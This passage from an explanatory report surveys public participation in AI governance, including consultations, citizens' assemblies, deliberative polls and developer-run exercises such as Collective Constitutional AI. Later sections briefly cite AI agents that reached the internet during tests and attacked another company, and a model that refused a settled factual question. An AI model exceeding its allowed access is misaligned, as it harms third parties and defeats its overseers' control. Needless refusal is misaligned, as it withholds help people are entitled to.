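Afterwards, the co-chairs published a summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, its recurring themes included narrowing global divides in AI, protecting human rights and children, and international cooperation. Almost any collection of submissions would have supported themes this broad, so it is hard to tell how much the written comments influenced the summary. A second session, which the United Nations plans to hold in New York in May 2027, may be a better test of respondents' influence.

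### When most responses oppose the government

The British government consulted on copyright and AI from December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wanted to let developers train models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Writers, musicians and other rights holders campaigned against the idea. About 10,000 people and organisations replied through the official website. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 3 per cent of them supported the government's option, 7 per cent wanted no change to the law, and 88 per cent wanted stronger copyright law that would require a licence in all cases.

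In March 2026, the government said that the opt-out was no longer its preferred approach. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, all the options were still under consideration. The respondents had helped to move the government away from the opt-out, but it had not adopted the policy they wanted.

They also had allies in Parliament. The two chambers passed amendments on copyright back and forth until ministers accepted a compromise that required them to publish a report and an economic assessment by a legal deadline (Mishcon de Reya, *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*). *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) gives that deadline as nine months after the act passed. Ministers might have changed their minds without this pressure, but the deadline meant that they could not quietly set the responses aside.

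Britain held a much larger debate in 2003, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. The government paid for the debate, called "GM Nation?", and an independent board ran it. Over about six weeks that summer, people held roughly 675 local meetings and returned some 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

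The board suspected that people with strong views were more likely to come forward, so it also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the debate. They met in small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject and met again. They began with less settled opinions than the questionnaire respondents. As they learned more, they worried more about the risks but also became more willing to accept that some uses of the technology could be beneficial. A separate survey by the academics who evaluated the debate found that more people opposed GM food than supported it and that many were undecided, so the open debate had reflected the direction of public opinion but exaggerated its strength.

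In March 2004, the government rejected a general ban. It approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested because field trials found that growing them harmed wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got much of what they wanted in practice, although the government rejected their main demand. As with copyright, the responses mattered most where something else, such as the field trials, supported them.

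### Why the loudest answer may not be the commonest

"GM Nation?" illustrates self-selection, which affects every open consultation. Suppose 10 per cent of a population of one million strongly oppose a policy, and one in 100 of them responds. The other 900,000 people are content or indifferent, and only one in 2,000 of them responds. The government receives 1,000 hostile responses and 450 others, so 69 per cent of the responses come from a tenth of the population. Extending the deadline until ten times as many people have replied doesn't change that share if the ratio between the two groups' response rates stays the same. Random selection, which citizens' assemblies depend on, can reduce the problem.

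Self-selected responses can still be useful. Strong opponents may know something that others don't, or have more to lose, as writers did in the copyright consultation. A company can find a real flaw in a reporting rule even if it is not typical of the public. But the 88 per cent figure in the British consultation does not measure what British people think.

Organisations with paid staff also have an advantage because they can answer every question in every round. One participant in the EU process said that large technology companies had more people on their policy teams than all the civil-society organisations combined. Scassa similarly argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

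### Comments written by machine

Campaigns have long supplied letters for supporters to sign, and software makes it easy to submit fake comments in bulk. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, paid for by the broadband industry, had produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. One college student who opposed repeal had submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

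Investigators could spot many of these comments by their repeated text, a clue that language models remove. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used the model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. He used a program to submit them to the federal comment website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and later withdrew them. When he asked people to tell the machine's comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing, and current chatbots write far better than GPT-2.

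Fake comments should matter less under notice and comment than in an informal consultation, because the agency has to weigh arguments rather than count votes. But a company that wanted to delay a rule on frontier models could use AI to generate thousands of different technical objections, each plausible enough to need an answer. Checking identities would catch invented people, but it would also deter employees who would comment only anonymously, and it wouldn't stop a real person from submitting 500 pages written by a chatbot.

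### How well AI sorts the answers

Governments have begun to use AI to analyse the responses they receive. The Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* reports that Microsoft Copilot helped summarise an earlier consultation on AI in the public service. For the October sprint, ISED ran 64,600 answers through models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sorted them by theme and sentiment. Staff reviewed the work at several stages. ISED says that using the models saved months and that the system sorted answers correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

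The figure is hard to interpret because ISED did not explain how it measured success. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* says the prompts, thresholds and checks are also unclear. If the system miscategorised one answer in ten, it got about 6,500 wrong. That would hardly change the ranking of the most popular themes, but the system could easily miss a concern that appeared in 1 per cent of answers, or about 650. ISED did take advice from outside researchers on finding significant minority opinions.

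A summary can also be unfair even when responses are sorted accurately. ISED's report gave no figures for how many people held each view, so the technology news site BetaKit counted keywords in the published answers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. These counts give readers some idea of the balance, which the official summary did not, but they are rough. Someone who writes "ethical" may be worried or reassured, and words such as "investment" appeared in the questions themselves.

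In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the government's account of its experts' 32 reports with summaries he generated with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Geist found that the government's account presented trust as an agreed goal and left out most of this disagreement. He also relied on AI summaries, so his method has the same weakness as the government's, but anyone can check both against the original reports.

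Scassa found that ISED's summary softened the public's answers in a similar way. Its body records demands for strict regulation and penalties, but its conclusion describes a "general consensus" around standards, audits and AI education. She overstates the contrast a little, because the conclusion's passage on security repeats a call for strict liability laws. She also credits ISED with publishing the raw data, without which outsiders could not have made any of these criticisms. Caputo would go further and require agencies to document how they tested and monitored any AI system they use in a decision, so that courts and the public could examine it.

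Other tools are meant to improve the comments themselves. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that lets people search 3,653 documents on AI policy, ask questions about a bill and open the passage behind each answer. They can also read the bill as, for example, a developer or an ordinary citizen might, and draft changes to its text. In a test with 360 questions, the system found 83.0 per cent of the relevant evidence on average, compared with 80.5 per cent for the best alternative. Finding the right document was the hard part, since the score rose to 99.1 per cent on an easier test that supplied the documents in advance.

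Gaikwad and colleagues then watched 24 people use the system to read two AI bills that they knew little about. Most participants raised practical questions when asked what they would change, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it. Questions like these are more useful to an agency than a general statement of alarm. But participants rarely opened the sources behind the answers. They took a citation as a sign that an answer was reliable, so an error by the system could end up in many people's comments. The study did not test the drafting tools, and nobody has yet shown that comments written with their help are more likely to change a rule.

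## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Open consultations mostly attract people who have strong views or the time to respond. Citizens' assemblies reduce this problem by choosing members by lot, a method called sortition. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Pope's *Why isn't everyone doing this?* dates the first big modern assembly to 2004, in Vancouver, and calls the widely repeated figure of 1,000 assemblies worldwide a guess.

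### From the lottery to the official reply

The lottery usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample of residents. Culver City, California, writes to about 10,000 households, according to its *Civic Assemblies*. In the second stage, called stratification, organisers draw the members from the people who accept, in proportions that match the population on traits such as age, gender and place of residence.

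Suppose 500 people accept, and 300 of them are over 60, in a county where only a quarter of adults are that old. For an assembly of 40, the organisers would draw 10 members from the 300 older volunteers and 30 from the 200 younger ones. The assembly then has the right mix of ages, but stratification corrects only for traits the organisers measure. If people who distrust the government throw the invitation away, the assembly will have too few of them unless the organisers also ask about trust. Payment and childcare help bring in people who could not otherwise spare the time.

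Members next hear from and question experts and advocates on different sides. They discuss the evidence in small groups, where facilitators try to stop a few confident speakers from dominating. The members draft proposals, comment on each other's drafts and vote. The body that set up the assembly should then reply to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects, but it usually has no legal duty to do so.

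The people who choose the speakers and the question strongly influence the result. Organisers often appoint an advisory group whose members hold opposing views to check that the evidence is balanced.

A 2020 OECD review found that the average citizens' assembly had about 90 members and met for 19 days over almost a year. Smaller versions, often called citizens' juries or panels, averaged 34 people and four days. Costs also vary widely. Britain's 2020 climate assembly had 108 members, met over six weekends and cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member.

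A deliberative poll starts with a random sample too, but it produces survey results instead of recommendations. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. A poll usually takes a weekend and involves several hundred people. They don't have to agree on anything, and they answer in private, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group.

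A good deliberative poll also has a control group, which answers both questionnaires without deliberating. If support for slowing AI development rose from 50 to 62 per cent among participants and from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group, deliberation would account for about 8 of the 12 points. The method's weakness is that the organisers write the questions, so participants, unlike members of an assembly, can't propose a new rule.

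### Whether many people judge well together

The classic argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two answers, one of which is correct, and that each person has the same probability p of being right and their votes are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, that chance instead falls towards zero.

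In a group of 101 people, the majority is right when at least 51 people are. If each person independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the probability that exactly k are right is C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. Summing this over k from 51 to 101 gives the majority about an 84 per cent chance of being right. If each person's chance is only 45 per cent, the majority's chance is about 16 per cent.

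| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 29 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 71% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 29% | 16% | 0.1% |

A small change in how well informed members are can therefore make a reliable group unreliable, and the effect is larger in larger groups. This is a strong reason to spend money on good evidence before adding more members.

Votes are independent if one person's mistake doesn't make another person's mistake more likely. Votes in an assembly aren't independent, because all the members hear the same speakers. Suppose the briefing is sound three times out of four and misleading otherwise. Each member is right 60 per cent of the time after a sound briefing and 40 per cent of the time after a misleading one. On average, each member is still right 55 per cent of the time. But the majority of 101 members is now right only about 74 per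 cent of the time, because a misleading briefing usually leads most of them to the wrong answer. Adding more members cannot raise this above 75 per cent.

This matters for frontier AI because much of the evidence comes from developers. If a company wrongly believed that its agents could not reach the internet and told an assembly so, the members would probably all believe it too. Independent evaluators could give the members a second source.

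Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, adds an argument from diversity in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). People with different lives and training see a problem differently, so they tend to make different mistakes. In discussion, one member can notice what another has missed, and when the group combines its judgements, some of the errors cancel out. She draws on work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, including Page's formula for group estimates:

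squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose three people estimate how many months a rival needs to copy a new model, and the true answer is 10. They guess 4, 9 and 14, so the group's average is 9, one month out. Their squared errors average 17.7, and subtracting the variance of their guesses, 16.7, gives the squared error of the group's average, which is 1. Three other people all guess 6. Their squared errors average 16, so they are slightly better individually, but the group is four months out because their errors don't offset each other.

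Landemore concludes that a random sample of ordinary people can judge better than a small group of similar experts. When METR wrote its *Frontier Risk Report*, outsiders raised considerations that its small group had missed, which fits this argument, but those outsiders were also experts. Diversity doesn't help if nobody in the group knows the crucial fact, and people who differ in age and income may still share a misunderstanding about how AI works.

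The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. The question of whether a safeguard would stop thieves from copying a model's weights has one, at least in principle. But whether earlier medical advances are worth a slightly higher risk of disaster depends partly on what people value. The case for putting that question to an assembly is that everyone would bear the risk. Deliberative polls show that people learn and change their minds, but researchers can rarely check whether the new opinions are closer to the truth.

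### What panels on AI have discussed

Connected by Data, a British non-profit, has helped to collect more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI, according to its *tim weeknotes* (2026). Most of the best-known cases concern how companies or public bodies use AI.

| Process | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
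| Meta's Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Design of AI chatbots |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 in England | AI policy in general |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 | Deepfake advertisements |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 29 | The county's own use of AI |
| Utah Common Ground, 2026 | Anyone who wished to attend | AI's effects on communities |

Meta has run the largest of these, in partnership with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants met online in small groups and answered the same questions before and after deliberating. The 2023 forum drew participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like humans, and chatbots that draw on a user's earlier conversations, as long as users know. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports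 these results and also proposes a faster global consultation run by AI.

These answers could help a product team, but decisions about building or releasing a model are hard to trace to them. Meta chose the subjects and kept the power to decide. Rose (2026), who worked on the programme at Meta, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the forums have since grown into a joint effort by several companies to ask how they should design AI.

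The People's Panel on AI dealt more directly with the governance of frontier models. Connected by Data brought 11 randomly selected people to London during the week of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. They attended public events around the summit, questioned experts, and called for a global body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens. The panel did not take part in the summit itself, and no government had promised to respond.

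Taiwan has the clearest case of a panel on AI that led to a law. In 2024, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent deepfake advertisements, according to Tang, who was digital minister at the time. It then chose 447 people, who deliberated online in groups of ten. AI facilitated the discussion, and members had to persuade the rest of their group before an idea could go further. One proposal, which Tang described in SayIt's *Interview with Indo-Pacific journalists* (2025), was to label every advertisement "probably a scam" unless the person endorsing the product had signed it digitally.

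That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify who their advertisers are. The speed is impressive, but the government already wanted to act against the scams, and most of the detailed accounts come from Tang, who helped run the assembly.

### The assembly in Snohomish County

The assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, is the best-documented American example. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents met for three weekends in spring 2026 to advise the county government on its own use of AI. The county had planned for about 40 members, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still gives that number, but Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also reports 29 and adds that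 the group worked for around 40 hours.

Each member received $500. The members included a software engineer who used AI every day and a school behavioural specialist who was "very against AI". In small groups, they went through a list of AI tools the county already used, and several were surprised to find one that helps staff answer emergency calls. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these systems.

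Thirty-five recommendations received the 80 per cent support needed to pass. The members wanted county staff to say when they had used AI to answer an email, people to make all final decisions, and a board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the county's systems. A proposal that AI should not replace entire departments or types of job got 79 per cent, one vote too few if all 29 members voted. The final report still listed it among dozens of proposals with "broad support".

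The assembly also showed how much organisers control. Facilitators steered discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres to concentrate on what the county directly controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put them in an appendix. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members never heard from the employees who would have to follow their rules.

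Councilmembers said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. In July, the county council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). This recognition does not oblige the council to adopt any of the recommendations.

Utah Common Ground is a cheaper experiment run by a group of non-profit organisations. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes a meeting at a public library where residents listed the benefits and dangers of AI. The facilitator told them, "We are not deciding policy today." An organiser called the project an adaptation of citizens' assemblies, which she said can be costly. In an online poll, 93 per cent of respondents wanted stronger precautions for young people who use AI, and 90 per cent wanted protection for workers whose jobs AI threatens.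 Anyone could join the discussions, so these figures have the same self-selection problem as written comments.

None of these panels had to say how fast developers should build more capable AI. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) announced that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly planned to come closer to this question by discussing AI from early 2026. The assembly that met that year discussed food and climate instead. Democracy Without Borders reports that 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories met by video twice a week for seven weeks, which at least shows that a small global assembly is practical.

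### A city that made Harvard wait

A 1976 case from Cambridge, Massachusetts, is more relevant to the pace of research. Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a dangerous new organism might escape. After two crowded public hearings, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

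The city manager appointed the board's eight members rather than choosing them by lot. They included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, but nobody who did this kind of research. They met for more than 100 hours, heard scientists on both sides and had some of them debate each other. In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal guidelines required. It held that scientists could expose the public to risk only if "an informed citizenry" was willing to accept it. The council passed the main recommendations into law a month later.

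The moratorium gave the board's members time to learn the basic science before Harvard could start the experiments. Cambridge also had legal power over laboratories within its borders. Despite the delay and regulation, biotechnology companies began to settle in the city within a few years, and it later became one of the world's main centres for biotechnology.

A lay board on frontier AI would have neither advantage unless a government first ordered developers to wait. Otherwise, developers could finish several models before the board reported. They could also move a training run to another state or country much more easily than Harvard could move its biologists. Still, the case is good evidence that people without scientific training can judge a technical risk carefully and don't automatically vote to ban what they are asked to examine.

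### How many French proposals became law

President Macron promised to send the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations, a far stronger commitment than most assemblies receive. He created the convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. They met over seven weekends from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals, at a cost of more than €5 million. Macron rejected three of the proposals, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways, and the government weakened many others.

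In March 2021, before parliament had passed the main climate law, the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10 per cent of the proposals as adopted. People still disagree about the total because it depends on how they count proposals that the government changed.

For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most of the routes. This counts as an adopted proposal only under a generous definition. The members took a stricter view, rating the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10 in February 2021.

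The convention therefore changed French law, but it had no power to protect its proposals after it ended. An assembly on AI could avoid some of the confusion if the government agreed beforehand to state, by a fixed date, whether it had accepted, changed or rejected each proposal.

### A global assembly as a witness

In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for slower development, Landemore and Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They and Andrew Sorota had already made a general case for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). The new essay describes a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The fear that China will win is the companies' main argument against binding rules, so ending the larger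 race would remove that argument.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a situation named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter could leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. For AI, the stag is a shared slowdown that gives people time to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country can get by racing.

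Suppose each side gets 3 if it races, 4 if both slow down, and 0 if it slows down alone. If q is the chance that the other side slows down, slowing down yields 4q on average, which beats racing only if q is above 75 per cent. If better information raises q from 60 to 90 per cent, the average rises from 2.4 to 3.6, which is more than the 3 from racing. Each side then trusts the other enough to slow down without being forced.

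Trust doesn't help if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. If racing against a side that has slowed down is worth 5, each side will cheat even when it is certain that the other won't. President Trump appears to see the race this way. When reporters asked him in September about a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

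Whether people see a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. If winning alone is worth 5, but the race ends in a disaster worth 0 with probability d, the average value of trying to win alone is 5(1 − d). This is less than the 4 from a shared slowdown if d is above 20 per cent. People who put the danger at 30 per cent therefore see a stag hunt, while those who put it at 5 per cent see a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang take the first view when they say a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone.

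They argue that trust requires both verification and a witness that all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could provide verification. But the companies choose these evaluators and set the thresholds for evaluation, so a rival government has little reason to accept the results. An assembly that represents the world's population, and is independent of both the companies and national governments, could be a more credible witness. Its members would have no careers at a developer to protect, and nobody could know in advance whom to bribe.

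### Mandate, enforcement and China

A global assembly would have a weak claim to decide for everyone, since no election or treaty would have authorised its roughly 100 members to speak for eight billion people. An assembly of 105 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from China and four from the United States. American politicians would probably object that only four Americans had a say in a decision about their country's most valuable companies.

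The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research relying on sortition and deliberation should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics, the large groups of citizens whose shared opinions shape politics over time. The members of a global assembly may learn a great deal in seven weeks, but the rest of the public does not learn along with them, and voters may reject a conclusion whose reasons they never heard.

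An assembly also could not make a company or a government obey. Landemore accepts this in her August essay, where she compares a global agreement on AI principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, and many countries that signed it violate it daily, but it gives campaigners and governments something to cite. She suggests countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or supplies of AI chips. But governments and companies would have to impose those penalties, and the US administration, which has rejected a slowdown, has great influence over the supply of chips.

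The proposal could fail over Chinese participation alone. Organisers could hardly recruit a random sample in China without the government's permission, and members who criticised Chinese developers might face trouble at home. If the Chinese government selected or instructed the members, the US government would not accept the assembly as independent. If China did not take part, the assembly could not reliably judge whether Chinese companies had slowed down, which is what American companies and officials most want to know.

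Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and verify that its members comply. The coalition would have enforcement powers that a citizens' assembly lacks, but both governments would first have to want the treaty. An assembly might help by showing them that people in both countries would accept a slowdown.

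### Linking local assemblies to the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI would give public deliberation a more modest international role. Davies proposed it in his submission to the UN Global Dialogue, and a white paper with three co-authors followed on July 6, 2026, as the Dialogue opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, among the organisations behind it.

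*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies's summary of the white paper, asks the leaders of international bodies to create "docking points", fixed places in their meetings where they must consider the results of public deliberation. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for connecting them. Some of the white paper's evidence that participation can succeed comes from climate policy, where the French experience suggests caution.

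Davies's colleagues had earlier considered several designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), including a network of local dialogues that follow a common method and an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to discuss AI. A standing climate assembly, for example, might discuss the environmental effects of data centres. Such designs cost less than a new global assembly, but the answers are harder to combine because each group discusses slightly different evidence.

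By September 2026, the campaign was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website. About 30 organisations support the campaign, nearly all universities, research institutes and non-profit groups. Governments and the United Nations would have to create the docking points, and have not yet agreed to do so.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

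An assembly that takes weeks or months to reach a view can't handle every kind of decision about AI. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) divides the work into four tasks.

| Task | Suitable for an assembly? |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes |
| Find the technical cause of an incident | No |
| Choose a response in an emergency | Only by setting limits for officials in advance |
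| Judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly | Yes |

Diagnosis needs speed and specialised knowledge, and giving assembly members enough detail to do it could create an information hazard. An emergency also leaves no time to deliberate, but an assembly could meet beforehand and decide, for example, when officials may order a developer to shut down a model. Officials could then act within hours while respecting limits that the public had helped to set. Rose makes a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to apply them.

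The boundary between values and facts is less clear than this suggests. People can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of how large it is, and experts disagree widely about the risks of frontier AI. The Cambridge board also judged whether particular laboratory safeguards were good enough, which is partly a technical question. It did this well, but it had months to work and scientists willing to explain the subject. The case against using an assembly to diagnose incidents therefore rests more on time and secrecy than on ordinary people's ability to understand the evidence.

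The attack on Hugging Face shows how this division could work. An assembly could have decided in advance how soon a developer must tell the public that its agents have attacked another company. Engineers would still have had to find out how the agents reached the internet. Afterwards, a second assembly could have judged whether OpenAI had supervised its tests properly and told the public enough. To do that, it would have needed access to the company's internal records, which California's Attorney General had to subpoena.

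## Consultations run by AI developers

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all consulted the public, mostly on how their models should behave. A company can run a consultation quickly and use the answers directly in training, but it also chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers.

### From public statements to a trained model

The best-documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a model uses them to choose between pairs of answers. If the principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful", the model picks the more respectful answer, and training then makes answers like it more likely. A developer can therefore change how a model behaves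 by changing the list. Anthropic wanted to see what would happen if the list came from the public.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.
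2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. They kept the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
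5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model.
6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's.

### How Polis finds common ground

Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website for large group discussions. Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this a user-opinion matrix. Polis uses it to place people on a two-dimensional map, close to others who vote as they do, and then divides the map into opinion groups. Nobody has to state a party or an ideology. Anthropic's exercise produced two groups. The paper lists 708 people in one and 386 in the other, for a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the number of participants it gives.

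Polis then gives each statement s a group-informed consensus score, which Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. If there are more groups, Polis multiplies in a term for each. To keep a few votes from producing extreme estimates, it calculates each probability as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), so a statement with two votes, both in favour, gets 75 per cent rather than 100.

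Suppose group A has 800 people, group B has 200, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | People in favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should explain its answers clearly" | 86% | 86% | 860 | 0.74 |
| "The AI should never refuse a request" | 100% | 40% | 880 | 0.40 |

The second statement would win an ordinary vote because everyone in the larger group supports it. The first has a much higher score because both groups support it. Anthropic's limit of 95 ideas put the cut-off score at about 0.72, so only the first statement would have entered the constitution.

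*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI, but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The score offers some protection against this, but only to minorities that form a group of their own. No group's support can exceed 100 per cent, so a statement can reach 0.72 only if at least 72 per cent of each group agrees with it. But if 5 per cent of participants are blind and object strongly to a statement, and they are spread evenly across both groups, their votes lower support in each group by only about five percentage points.

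The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) avoids this by measuring consensus as the lowest level of support in any group. The two measures can rank statements differently. A statement with 100 per cent support in one group and 70 per cent in the other ranks above one with 80 per cent in both on the Polis score (0.70 to 0.64), but below it on the lowest-support measure.

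Selecting for consensus also discards the disagreements, which may be what a decision-maker most needs to understand. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for online public participation, instead used Polis to collect votes on AI governance and then had participants discuss the five most divisive statements. Opinions moved closer together, though more on some statements than others. A consultation on how fast to develop AI would probably need a similar discussion, because selecting by consensus score could eliminate every specific proposal.

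### What the public's principles changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the standard model. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harm, but the paper labels the harm score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

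The public model was also more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model declined political questions more often, so its answers matched the views of American political groups two to three percentage points less closely than the standard model's did. This can still be consistent with what the public wants, because people can hold strong political opinions and want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

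These comparisons show that a different constitution produces a different model, but they do not measure how faithfully the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each of its principles. The public model was only for research, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

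### What developers have asked since

| Exercise | What the developer asked | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023–24 | How could the public help set rules for AI? | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | Which of four answers is best? | One rule on political content became clearer |
| Anthropic's user interviews, 2025 | What do you hope for and fear from AI? | More research, but no specific change to Claude |
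| Microsoft's draft code of conduct, 2026 | What do you think of these rules? | Unknown until Microsoft revises the draft |

None of these companies had a legal duty to respond to what people told it.

OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, offered $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow. vTaiwan took part in one of the teams. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. Many teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which suggests that the results of a single consultation may go out of date quickly.

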